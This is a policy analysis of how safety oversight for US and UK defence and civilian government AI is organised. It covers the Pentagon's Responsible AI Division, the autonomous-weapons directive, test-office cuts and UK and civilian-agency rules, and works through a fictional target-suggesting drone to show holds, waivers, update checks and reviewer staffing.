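GAO answered the case for speed by arguing that Responsible AI helps the department adopt AI faster. Drawing on the department's 2022 plan, it reasoned that people hesitate to use systems they do not trust, and that they adopt systems sooner when careful testing gives them grounds for trust.

The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 give some support to GAO's claim, because the restrictions that followed effectively took the system out of use. More testing beforehand might have delayed Patriot a little but kept it available when it was needed. The claim is plausible but unproven, because GAO did not measure whether projects that followed the tenets reached users sooner.

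In a survey of defence IT leaders, 43% cited governance and compliance obstacles as a top reason projects stalled, according to MeriTalk's *The Pentagon’s Push From Lab to Operational AI*, a trade publisher's summary of its own research. That fits Hegseth's complaint, but 44% cited inadequate cybersecurity planning, and only 27% of agencies had approved frameworks for governing AI. Some delays may therefore come from doing safety work too late or without clear rules, rather than from doing too much of it.

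GAO's argument is also risky for safety staff, because if speed is their main justification, they will find it hard to defend a check that should slow a project down. According to CDAO officials, the Responsible AI Division was meant to speed up adoption through rigorous testing and monitoring, and to streamline policy barriers. That would put its staff in an awkward position if they concluded that a particular barrier should stay.

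### The AI office's new reporting line

Until August 2025, the head of the CDAO reported to the deputy secretary, the department's second most senior civilian. The department then moved the office under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who is responsible for developing new technology. According to MeriTalk, the move was meant to unify efforts to accelerate AI and data modernisation.

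A safety concern from the Responsible AI Division now has to pass through one more senior official to reach the deputy secretary, and that official has a strong interest in speed. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that Hegseth placed the team that removes barriers in the same under secretary's office. One reporting line therefore includes those who develop AI, those who can waive requirements and those who promote safe use. NASA's shuttle safety staff had a similar conflict.

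Being close to researchers could also help the division influence systems early. The council's lapse began months before the move, so the move did not cause it, and the council resumed meeting in the month the move took place. It is too early to tell how the new reporting line has affected safety, particularly with so few people in the division.

The department's wider problem may be that too many offices have some responsibility. At a hearing in May 2025, Representative Don Bacon said the department had plenty of senior people but "too little clarity in who is responsible for what". At least four checks may apply to AI weapons, and they cover different issues.

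| Check in the US military | Main question | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon safety board | Could the weapon harm people by accident, including its own crew? | Military policy |
| Senior review of autonomous weapons | Should the department develop or field this kind of autonomy? | Directive 3000.09, a department policy |
| Legal review | Would the weapon be lawful to use? | Department policy and the law of war |
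| Operational testing | Does the weapon work in realistic conditions? | Mostly statute |

### Who approves an autonomous weapon?

Directive 3000.09 is the department's policy on autonomy in weapons, last reissued in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Both kinds must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...".

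Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials at two points. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon. Before it enters service, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The early review is useful because the design is still cheap to change, and the later one can use test results.

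The directive exempts several kinds of weapon from this senior review, including semi-autonomous weapons and operator-supervised systems that defend a staffed base or crewed vehicle against sudden or very heavy attacks. For example, a gun that automatically shoots down drones approaching a staffed base would probably be exempt if an operator watches and can intervene. If the Army put the same gun on an uncrewed vehicle and sent it out to find and attack enemy trucks, it would need the senior review.

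The exemption for defensive systems makes sense because they have to react faster than people can. But it would probably cover Patriot in automatic mode, even though Patriot has shot down friendly aircraft. Exempt weapons still need testing and other reviews.

The deputy secretary can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, when there is an urgent military need. It is less clear whether the new Barrier Removal Board could also set aside parts of the directive. Hegseth gave the board power over requirements not set by statute, and the directive is a policy. His strategy does not mention the directive, and a statement that the board cannot waive the directive's reviews would remove the doubt.

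The Pentagon's definitions of autonomous weapons determine which weapons need a senior review, so a vague definition can allow a dangerous weapon through without one. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued that people still disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means and that the Pentagon should update its definitions.

President Trump ordered an update to the directive on 5 June 2026, as part of a wider memo on AI in national security. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the memo also called for AI systems to be reliable, controllable and protected from interference. The department had 90 days to update its policy, according to *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, Formosa Deportiva's Spanish-language version of a Bloomberg article. The deadline passed in early September, but it is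 unclear whether the department has issued a new version.

The department revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the new text envisages AI starting actions while people monitor them, and that future warfare may require fully autonomous systems. The doctrine states that clear ethical guidelines are needed but does not provide them. A Pentagon official said that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

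Both statements can be true, since the doctrine describes a possible future and the official described current practice. But monitoring an AI system is harder than starting each action, as the Patriot crews found. If the revised directive allows more weapons of this kind, reviewers will need good evidence that operators can notice a mistake and stop it in time.

### Lawful weapons can be unsafe

A legal review is an assessment of whether international law would forbid a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires its member states to carry out these reviews. Britain has joined the protocol, and although the United States has not, its own policy requires lawyers to review new weapons.

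The lawyers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering and whether troops can aim it at a particular military target. Safety engineers ask different questions. A launcher that sometimes fires while sailors are loading it could be lawful, because the law of war is not mainly concerned with accidents to a weapon's own crew. A chemical shell would be illegal even if it were safe to handle and fired reliably.

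The safety and legal reviews overlap more for AI weapons. If a target-recognition model often mistakes ambulances for armoured vehicles, a safety engineer would count the error as a hazard, and a lawyer might conclude that troops could not aim the weapon properly. Both need the same test results, and a lawyer who sees only a written description of the model would have trouble judging it. Retraining the model could also make an earlier legal opinion unreliable.

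### The Pentagon's test office lost half its staff

The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees tests of major weapons under realistic conditions, with ordinary troops and a simulated enemy. Congress created it in 1983 because it did not trust the services to judge their own weapons. The director answers to the defense secretary and reports to Congress. A major weapon normally cannot enter full production until Congress has received the office's report on it.

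In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from more than 90 to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior executive) and ended its contractor support. He said the office did redundant work that the law did not require, and that the cuts would save over $300 million a year.

The services still run most of the tests themselves, so the main effect of the cut is probably that fewer independent people can examine test plans and question favourable results. Some of the old work may well have been redundant. But the department made the cut shortly before it decided to deploy new AI models much more often, which gives testers more to examine.

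Independent testing also needs someone to act on what it finds. Tests had exposed one of Patriot's faults before the 2003 shootdowns, but the Army had not fixed it. A larger test office would have helped only if it could have persuaded the Army to fix the fault.

### Britain names a responsible officer

In November 2024, the UK Ministry of Defence set its rules for AI in a policy called JSP 936, which requires each of the ministry's main organisations to have a Responsible AI Senior Officer. The officer must make sure the organisation applies the ministry's ethical principles for AI, manages the risks of its projects and refers serious concerns to more senior people.

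This approach differs from a central division like the CDAO's. If an Army team wants an AI tool that recommends which vehicles to attack, a senior officer within the Army must make sure someone assesses the risks, so the team cannot assume a distant office is responsible. The arrangement resembles Britain's aviation duty holders, although a Responsible AI Senior Officer does not replace the commander who owns a particular risk.

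Naming one person to oversee AI safety only helps if that person has time for the job and the standing to refuse a popular project. A senior officer with many other duties could have as little time for it as the US National Guard's part-time safety officers, and might also work for the organisation that wants the AI tool.

The officers published a report on their work in 2025. They are responsible for applying the policy, so the report is more useful as a description of the arrangements than as an independent check on them. A stronger report would include the number of projects that officers delayed, changed or stopped, and the reasons.

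### Civilian agencies combine promotion and control

US civilian agencies also use AI widely. Felt and Pan (2026), in *Governance of AI*, count 3,611 federal uses of AI reported by April 2026. Agencies classed 445 of these, about 12%, as high-impact, which broadly means the AI could significantly affect people's rights or safety.

An April 2025 memo from the White House budget office, M-25-21, requires each agency to have a chief AI officer. Larger agencies must also have a governance board, chaired by the agency's deputy head or someone of similar rank. An agency must test high-impact AI and assess its likely effects before using it, and keep monitoring it afterwards. If the agency can't meet these requirements, it is supposed to stop using the system.

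A chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system after assessing its risks in writing. The officer must find that following the requirement would increase risk overall or unacceptably obstruct important work. For example, a disaster agency might want to use a new model to find flooded homes the day after a hurricane. People might die while the agency waits for a full test, so a waiver could be the safer choice.

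The same officer is also supposed to promote AI in the agency, and may be reluctant to stop a tool after spending a year persuading staff to adopt it. The board can help if it includes people with no stake in the project and sees the test results as well as the officer's summary. The memo does not cover national security systems, so its rules do not fill the gaps in the oversight of military AI.

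Agencies can fail at even basic reporting, and a chief AI officer cannot assess a system that nobody has listed. Most agencies have had to publish lists of their AI uses since 2020, but *GAO Says SBA Did Not Consistently Report AI Use Cases* (Collins, 2026) reports that the Small Business Administration did not publish its first until March 2026. In earlier years, its officials had believed it had nothing to report. In 2024 they kept an internal list but did not publish it, citing missing documentation and staff turnover.

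By September 2025, GAO had counted 94 government-wide requirements on federal AI and ten oversight groups, according to *GAO Unveils Framework to Assess AI Competitiveness* (Edwards, 2026). A lack of rules is therefore probably not the main problem. A small agency may need help applying those requirements more than it needs another group to supervise it.

Government AI institutes can provide some of this help. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation employ specialists who test advanced models and develop testing methods. The UK institute also publishes free software for running these tests. An agency with no AI testers of its own could use these methods instead of developing new ones, and ask the specialists to help interpret the results.

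Neither institute approves agencies' AI systems, and their tests of a general-purpose model cannot replace an agency's own. An institute might find that a model rarely helps hackers, but a benefits agency also needs to know how often the model would wrongly flag an honest claim as fraud. To measure that, the agency needs its own records and staff who know what a valid claim looks like.

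## How could safety roles for defence and government AI be designed?

A sensible design would let safety staff delay a dangerous AI system, but a named commander could overrule them in writing for a limited time. The staff would work closely with each project but answer to someone outside it. Low-risk projects would get a quick check, which would leave reviewers more time for systems that can kill people.

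Armed forces and companies already use most of these features, but nobody seems to have tried them all together on military AI. Published proposals also cover testing in more detail than authority. *Safe and Effective* (2025), a study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, makes eight recommendations to the US Defense Department on developing and testing AI, but none specifies who may stop a system that performs badly in tests.

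### A drone that suggests targets

A fictional example makes the choices easier to compare. An army wants a small drone that films the ground, picks out enemy armoured vehicles and suggests them as targets. An operator must approve each strike. The US military already has software that does part of this job. According to GAO, the Pentagon's Maven project, which began in 2017, automatically detects and identifies objects in images and video.

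Under US policy the drone would probably count as semi-autonomous and be exempt from the senior review of autonomous weapons, so its safety would depend mainly on the army's own staff.

The programme manager buys the drone and has to deliver it on time. A safety engineer works with his team every day, but the army's safety office sets her pay and decides whether she keeps her job. The division commander leads the brigades that will use the drone, and each brigade has a safety officer who also answers to the safety office. The table shows one way to divide the decisions among them, with illustrative time limits.

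| Step | Who decides | What safety staff can do | Who settles a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Programme manager | Demand a written answer within five working days | Acquisition executive, who is in charge of the army's purchases |
| Test | Programme manager | Stop a dangerous test, or hold the next stage for up to ten working days | Acquisition executive |
| Fielding | Division commander | Stop any use outside the tested limits | Corps commander, one level above the division |
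| Model update | Programme manager | Hold the update for up to two working days | Acquisition executive |
| Near miss | Brigade commander, or the safety office if other brigades may have the same fault | Suspend the drone's suggestions for up to 72 hours | Corps commander |

### Mandate and reporting line

Safety staff need a written mandate that states which systems they cover. A memo is the quickest way to give them one, but it is easy to ignore. According to KJZZ, Alissa Czyz of GAO pointed out that the Pentagon's Responsible AI tenets are only a memo, not a department instruction.

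An instruction has more force, but the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board can waive requirements that are not in statute. A law is the hardest to waive and the slowest to correct if lawmakers get it wrong. It also protects an office's duties better than it protects the office's staff. The law requires the Pentagon's operational test office to report every year (DOT&E, *FY 2025 Annual Report*, 2026), yet Hegseth was able to halve its staff. To preserve such a check, lawmakers would also have to set a minimum number of staff.

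The mandate must also cover the right systems. CNAS advises the department to list the characteristics that make a system hard to test or maintain, rather than rely on a broad definition of AI or on self-reporting by suppliers and programme offices. Projects with those characteristics would get extra oversight. The drone would qualify because it learned from examples and may behave differently after an update. An old autopilot that engineers understand well would not, even if it could be called AI.

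An army developing a drone has three realistic places to put its safety engineer. If she reports to the programme manager, she will learn the most about the drone and have the least protection. The army's safety office is outside the programme, although the army's leaders may want the drone as much as the manager does. An office covering the whole defence department would be more independent still, but it would be further from the work and have many more systems to follow. The army's safety office seems the best compromise as long as she can send the department a copy of any serious objection, although some commanders will regard the office as a nuisance.

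### Advise, hold or stop

The most important design choice is what safety staff can do when a manager disagrees with them, for example after an engineer finds that a drone mistakes tractors for armoured vehicles.

| Authority | What the engineer can do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Tell the programme manager about the tractors | The manager can ignore her |
| Require a written answer | Make the manager explain in writing why he is going ahead | A few hours of work, and the answer may be perfunctory |
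| Hold | Pause the next stage for a fixed time, unless a senior official lifts the hold sooner | Days of delay, sometimes for a false alarm |
| Stop | Halt the work until a named official overrules her | Possibly long delays, and senior people must be available to decide |

Before the drone is in use, a temporary hold is probably a better default than the power to stop the programme. Ten days is enough time to repeat a test and show the acquisition executive the result, and because the hold then expires, the safety engineer cannot block the programme by doing nothing. On the test range, however, she needs the power to stop a test, because a person may be standing in front of an armed drone.

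The army should also consider what happens when the system is off. If safety staff suspend the drone's suggestions, operators can still look for vehicles in the video themselves, though they will find fewer. Suspending an air-defence system could let a missile through. The brigade's safety officer can therefore have more power over the drone than over a system like Patriot.

### What else do safety staff need?

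A strong mandate achieves little if the engineer has no time to test the drone or cannot see the results. Time and access to results attract less attention than the authority to stop work, and managers can withhold them more quietly.

| Choice | Cheaper option | Stronger option | Cost of the stronger option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected time | Commanders release a safety officer when they can | A full-time post, or fixed days that only a senior officer can take away | Fewer people to operate the drones |
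| Skills | A short course for existing safety officers | A team that combines AI testing, weapon safety and combat experience | High pay, and competition with AI companies |
| Security clearance | Vet reviewers when a project asks for them | Vet a group in advance | Money spent on people the army may not need, and more people who know its secrets |
| Access to data | The supplier's summary of its tests | The original images, results and logs, and a copy of the model | A more expensive contract and a higher risk of leaks |
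| Protection from reprisal | A general ban on punishing people who raise concerns | People outside the programme decide on pay, removal and access | It becomes harder to remove someone who does the job badly |
| Tracking of recommendations | Each unit keeps its own list | One database with an owner and deadline for each item, and a second person who confirms the fix | Staff time, and pressure to close items on paper |

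Reviewers should get security clearances in advance, because some commanders will object that a drone is too secret for them to see. A secret project can then get the same scrutiny as any other. The programme manager should not control reviewers' access, because he could then remove a critic by deciding that she no longer needed to see the test results.

Secrecy also makes it hard for the public to judge the reviewers. The army could publish yearly totals of reviews, holds and waivers without revealing what any drone can do.

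A manager who cannot dismiss an engineer for raising a safety concern may still retaliate by leaving her out of meetings or complaining that she is not a team player. He has less influence over her career if the safety office writes her appraisal, but the office must still find out whether her concern is valid or she is just being difficult. The office should also put in writing what staff may share and with whom. OpenAI's dispute with the safety researchers it dismissed in 2026 was partly about what they could tell outside evaluators.

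### Requirement: how reliable is reliable?

The army's first draft requires the drone to identify enemy vehicles "reliably". CNAS recommends that Responsible AI offices work with engineers to turn such principles into measures that testers can check. The safety engineer starts by asking how many of the drone's suggestions would be wrong.

Suppose the drone films 10 enemy armoured vehicles and 990 civilian vehicles. It finds 90% of the enemy vehicles, so it suggests nine real targets. The number of wrong suggestions depends on how often it mistakes a civilian vehicle for an enemy one.

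| Civilian vehicles wrongly picked out | Wrong suggestions per 1,000 vehicles | Share of all suggestions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 69% |
| 0.5% | 5 | 35% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 10% |

In the top row, the drone classifies about 98% of vehicles correctly, but most of its suggestions are still wrong because civilian vehicles are so much more common. A supplier could truthfully advertise 98% accuracy even though the drone should not be used.

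The engineer asks for a target of 0.1%. The programme manager thinks this will cost too much and proposes 0.5%. The engineer demands a written answer, and he replies that the stricter target would delay the drone by four months. The acquisition executive reads both arguments and sets the target at 0.1% for daylight, with no promise about performance at dusk. The engineer does not get everything she wanted, but the army now knows the limits of the drone it is buying.

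The contract has to give safety staff the means to check the system. CNAS wants contracts to require suppliers to disclose which parts of a system use AI in ways that make it harder to test, because testers and users may otherwise not know that the AI is there. It also wants operators to work with developers from early on. An experienced operator might point out, for example, that local farmers often tow long metal pipes, which look like gun barrels from above.

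*Governing AI Technologies in Military Systems from the Bottom Up* (Nadibaidze, 2025) collects suggestions from 47 experts, including lawyers, soldiers and engineers. One is a contract clause that lets users demand changes at no extra cost if the system's performance drifts and weakens human control. This would protect the army from depending on a supplier who charges for every correction, although suppliers would presumably raise their initial price. Nobody has measured whether the experts' suggestions prevent accidents.

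### Test: when the simulator is too kind

Simulation is the cheapest way to test the drone, but it can be misleading. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* reports that an air combat AI program tested by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, easily beat a human pilot in a simulator. In a real aircraft, with a test pilot ready to take over, the unusual manoeuvres that had excited the developers led test pilots to switch the program off. Josh Wallin, who wrote the CNAS study, concluded that developers should involve operators much earlier. The study similarly recommends considering early on whether operators can understand what the system is doing, since they may refuse to use tactics that make no sense to them.

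DOT&E says that range safety, security, cost and logistics also limit live testing. CNAS recommends giving testers and contractors shared simulation tools that have already been checked, so that each programme need not build its own. It also argues that test safety rules should reflect the different risk to people when a system has no crew. A test of an unarmed drone over an empty range could then need fewer precautions than a test flight with a pilot, which would save time without endangering anyone.

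Testers show the fictional drone recorded video of 3,000 different civilian vehicles in daylight, and it wrongly picks out none of them. If its true error rate were 0.1%, the chance of it making no errors would be about 5% (0.999³⁰⁰⁰), so the drone has probably met the requirement. The vehicles have to be different because 3,000 pictures of one truck would prove very little. At dusk, however, the drone wrongly picks out 30 of 3,000, or 1%.

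The programme manager wants to release the drone for use at any hour, because the enemy often moves at dusk. The engineer puts the release on hold. Within the ten days, the acquisition executive approves the drone for daylight use only and orders work on the dusk problem. The supplier adds a simple program that blocks suggestions when the light is too low.

This resembles two techniques in the Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2026), which covers testing during development. Runtime assurance means checking a system's behaviour while it runs and restricting the system if it leaves safe limits. Task-based certification means approving a system for particular tasks. The guidebook also covers adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the system fail, for example by covering a tractor with a camouflage net or painting an armoured vehicle to look like a bus.

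### Can the review be quick enough?

Delay is a serious objection, because soldiers may die while a useful drone waits for approval. But most AI projects are much less dangerous than the drone, and reviewing them all the same way would waste time. Wallin said that an AI tool for personnel work should face very different tests from a weapon, and warned that treating them alike could slow the department down.

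Some of the experts in Nadibaidze's study suggested sorting systems into four tiers of risk. The examples and deadlines here are illustrative.

| Tier | Example | Review before use | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | A tool that summarises repair manuals | A short checklist | 2 working days |
| Medium | A tool that plans supply routes | One reviewer from outside the project | 10 working days |
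| High | The target-recognition drone | A review board with the original test results | 30 working days |
| Untenable | A weapon whose behaviour its own developers cannot predict | None, because the army should not buy it | None |

A review deadline needs a rule for what happens when reviewers miss it. If projects can then go ahead automatically, a manager can get them through without a full review by submitting 40 cases at once. But slow reviewers can block any project that has to wait for them. Automatic approval seems reasonable for low-risk tools. For the drone, the decision should pass to the acquisition executive, with a note that the review is incomplete.

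Managers may also describe a risky project as harmless to get a quicker review. Someone outside the project should therefore choose its review tier, or at least check a random sample of the managers' choices.

Even with these rules, the drone's review would miss Hegseth's target of having new models in use within 30 days of their public release. The review might also be too short. In the AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, the institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, said that testing and risk assessment typically take much longer than the timescales of the Pentagon's four contracts for commercial frontier models. War on the Rocks (2025), a defence publication, argues that faster fielding requires faster test results. Speeding up tests seems a better way to save time than skipping them, but it requires funding for extra testers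 and equipment.

### Fielding: the commander signs

If the programme manager, the safety engineer and a review board all approve a drone, each may assume that someone else is responsible for what it does. The division commander should therefore sign by name for the risk of using it within the tested limits. The signature should lapse when that commander leaves, so that their successor has to read the evidence before signing.

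Safety staff advise and enforce the limits, but they do not sign off on the drone's use. If they did, the commander could blame them after an accident, and they would have a reason to defend the drone against criticism.

Operators also need to know what the commander has signed for. In Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026), Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said that troops must be able to tell when it may be inappropriate to leave a decision to a machine. For the drone, this means training operators on its mistakes. Trainers can insert wrong suggestions into a simulated mission and count how many the operators catch.

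Suppose a brigade commander wants to use the drone at dusk because enemy vehicles are about to move towards his troops. The brigade's safety officer objects. The commander cannot lift the limit himself, so he asks the corps commander for a waiver.

The safety officer can estimate the harm the waiver might cause. The drones will film about 4,000 vehicles over three evenings, all but 40 of them civilian. At the dusk error rate of 1%, they will wrongly suggest about 40 civilian vehicles as targets. In training, operators caught 95% of wrong suggestions, so they would approve about two strikes on civilians (40 × 5%). In daylight, with an error rate of at most 0.1%, the expected number of such strikes would be no more than 0.2.

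Those numbers are more useful to the corps commander than a vague warning, but she still has to weigh them against the lives that may be lost if she holds back the drones. She could grant the waiver on the condition that a second operator checks each suggestion. If each operator independently missed 5% of errors, together they would miss only 0.25%. But two people looking at the same blurry video will tend to make the same mistakes, so the true benefit would be smaller.

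### Waivers that expire

Wartime urgency is the strongest argument for letting commanders overrule safety staff. KJZZ quotes Hegseth complaining in January 2026 that the Pentagon works on "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years". A unit attacking at dusk cannot wait for a committee, so the corps commander must be able to grant a waiver within hours, by radio if necessary. If nobody can reach her, the division commander could grant one for 24 hours and report it afterwards.

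The waiver should state who granted it, which limit it lifts, why, what extra precautions apply and when it ends, which in this example would be after 72 hours. Some rules should never be waived, such as those requiring an operator to approve each strike and the drone to keep its recordings, which are needed to learn whether the decision was a mistake.

Waivers need an expiry date because leaving a permanent one in place takes no effort. If the brigade renews its dusk waiver three times, soldiers have an ongoing need for the drone at dusk, when it does not work well enough, and this is no longer an emergency. The third renewal should automatically start a project to fix the drone.

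This makes a risk visible to at least one more senior person before it is taken and lets the safety office later compare what commanders expected with what happened, though it will not stop a determined commander from taking a foolish risk.

### Model update: a new version every week

A month later, the enemy starts covering vehicles with nets, and the drone misses many of them. The supplier retrains the model within days. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told the CNAS audience that AI updates may come in hours and days, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. He said that a model without them will go stale.

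The drone's original review took 30 working days, so repeating it for every update is not feasible. Shanahan tentatively suggested that units could have their own qualified AI testers, since sending every update back to a central test facility would not work during a war. A tester in the brigade would understand local conditions, but would also be under the same pressure as the people who wanted the update.

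The army could automatically test each new version on a standard set of images, including every image the drone has got wrong before. A tester in the brigade would then try the new version on recent local video. If the update stayed within agreed error rates, the programme manager could release it the same day, but an update that gave the drone a new task, such as recognising boats, would need a new review.

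The department would have to develop much of this. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* observes that the Pentagon lacks standard, enforceable safety benchmarks for AI, and proposes a common framework for comparing models. The test images should change over time, because a supplier who knows them can train the model to pass. CNAS recommends that testers and operators keep revising the measures with the programme office, since a better technical score may not mean that a drone performs better in battle.

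According to MeriTalk, a Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 already sets rules for software that developers write with AI tools. A person must review and approve AI-generated changes to functions that are critical to safety or security. Teams must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. A similar record for the drone would let an investigator find out which version was running when something went wrong.

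In the fictional case, the new version finds the vehicles under nets, but its daylight error rate for civilian vehicles rises from below 0.1% to 0.3%. The safety engineer holds the update. The programme manager correctly replies that missing enemy vehicles is also dangerous. The acquisition executive lets one brigade use the new version for two weeks, with the old one still installed so that operators can switch back.

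The risk of a serious fault grows with each update. If each has a 2% chance of introducing a serious fault that the quick tests miss, the chance that at least one of 25 updates does so is about 40% (1 − 0.98²⁵). The army should therefore repeat the full review from time to time, even if every update has passed the quick tests. Experts in Nadibaidze's study proposed limiting how long a system can stay in use without a new review or test.

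An update can also cause problems when the updated system interacts with others. After its first study, CNAS (2025) studied interactions between autonomous systems. For instance, two types of drone might share sightings, and each could treat the other's mistaken sightings as confirmation of its own. Testing either type alone would not reveal this problem.

### Near miss: a tractor with a pipe

Ten days into the trial, a drone flags a tractor towing a long metal pipe as a possible target. The operator is about to approve the strike when a child climbs down from the cab. Nobody is hurt, and no outsider would know about the near miss.

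The operator reports it, which she is more likely to do if she has seen earlier reports lead to fixes rather than punishments. The brigade's safety officer saves the video and the version of the model, and suspends the drone's suggestions in that brigade, which he can do for 72 hours without asking anyone. The brigade commander objects because he needs the drones the next morning. He appeals to the corps commander, who lets him go back to the old version that evening.

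The safety office meanwhile has to decide whether other brigades are at risk. In this case, only one has the new version. If all had it, the office could suspend the suggestions everywhere, and each commander who still needed them would have to ask for a waiver.

An incident review then looks for the cause, separately from any disciplinary inquiry. The reviewers find that the test images included tractors and pipes, but no tractor pulling a pipe. They recommend adding such images to the standard test, retraining the model and changing the operators' screen to show a wider view before a strike.

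Each recommendation goes into the database with an owner and a deadline. The supplier cannot close a recommendation assigned to it by announcing that it has retrained the model. A tester from outside the programme has to run the tractor video again, along with similar scenes the supplier has not seen. If the programme manager refuses to pay for the new screen, the database should record that he accepted the risk, and the refusal should go to the division commander who authorises the drone's use.

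The requirement could have prevented this near miss if somebody had asked a local operator what civilian vehicles looked like. The reviewers should also record that nobody asked, because the next programme may be about to make the same mistake.

### How many reviewers would this take?

A rough calculation suggests that the Pentagon could review all its AI projects with a fairly small staff. Its components had reported 378 use cases by February 2026. If each needed 40 hours of review, and a reviewer worked 1,600 hours a year, then

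378 × 40 ÷ 1,600 ≈ 9.5 full-time reviewers

The 40 hours is an assumption. The next table varies it and the share of use cases that need a review.

| Hours per review | A quarter need review | Half need review | All need review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 40 | 2.4 | 4.7 | 9.5 |
| 160 | 9.5 | 18.9 | 37.8 |

Risk tiers make the estimate more realistic. Suppose 45 of the 378 systems are high-risk, about the same share that civilian agencies class as high-impact, and each takes 400 hours to review. The other 333 take eight hours each. The total is 20,664 hours, or about 13 reviewers, who would spend 87% of their time on the high-risk systems.

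Checking updates could double this estimate. If each of the 45 high-risk systems had one update a month, and a person spent 40 hours checking each update, that would add 21,600 hours a year, or 13.5 reviewers. This is a good reason to automate most of the checks on routine updates. The estimates also leave out safety engineers who work with a project full time, incident reviews and any use cases that components have not reported.

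The result happens to be close to the ten posts authorised for the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, which had filled only three of them. But the division does not review every case itself, so most of the reviewers would have to work for the Army, the Navy and other components.

Finding qualified safety staff may be harder than paying for them. Until the US Department of Defense finishes identifying its AI workforce, it cannot reliably forecast how many of these staff it will need, as GAO warned in 2023. It also cannot easily list the experts that one component could lend to another.

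A shared pool is still the most practical way to use scarce experts. A defence agency with ten AI projects might need a specialist in testing image recognition for only three weeks a year. With a pool, it could borrow one who had tested similar systems for the Army and already had clearance. According to KJZZ, officials told GAO that more access to people with Responsible AI expertise would help them.

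A specialist from the pool knows less about the drone than the engineer who works with it every day, and several programmes may want her in the same week. She should therefore work alongside the project's own safety engineer, not replace them. The pool also needs its own budget, because if programmes pay for each review, the ones that most need a specialist may decide not to request one.

### A civilian agency that buys its AI

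A civilian agency can use the same design with fewer people. For example, a benefits agency might buy a model that flags suspicious claims and have a caseworker decide whether to delay the payment. An error would be less dramatic than a wrong strike, but it could leave a family without its rent money.

Stopping the model is much safer here, since caseworkers can go back to choosing by hand which claims to check. The agency can therefore give its safety reviewer full authority to stop the model, and the stop holds until a named official overrules her. That official should be the head of the benefits programme, who answers for wrong decisions about claims. The chief AI officer is a weaker choice, because that job also involves promoting AI.

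The agency relies on its contract for much of the protection that engineers provide for the drone. It did not build the model and may not be able to examine it, so it needs the right to test the model on its own past claims and to receive notice before the supplier changes anything. Otherwise the supplier could update the model overnight, and caseworkers would find out only when the number of flagged claims jumped. The contract could require two weeks' notice and keep the old version available for a month. Agencies should also share such clauses with one another, in line with GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), which advises collecting and applying lessons from past purchases.

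Near misses are different too. A caseworker who spots that the model has flagged an honest claim can clear it in a minute and forget about it. The agency should record these corrections and look for patterns, for example among people who have recently moved house. Successful appeals provide another check, although they leave out people who do not appeal.

Civilian agencies have the same shortage of experts. FedTech's *The AI Use That's Producing Results for Federal Agencies* (2026) reports that staff cuts at the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, removed 63 employees who worked on AI. According to GAO, the Department of Veterans Affairs reported trouble hiring AI staff, finding enough technical resources and complying with federal policy.

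Few agencies would need a full-time reviewer for high-impact systems alone. Agencies have reported 445 high-impact uses, which would be about eight each if spread evenly across the 56 agencies in the inventory. If each use took 40 hours a year to review, an agency would need 320 hours, or a fifth of one person's time. Five such agencies could share a reviewer, but each would still need its own official with the authority to switch a model off.
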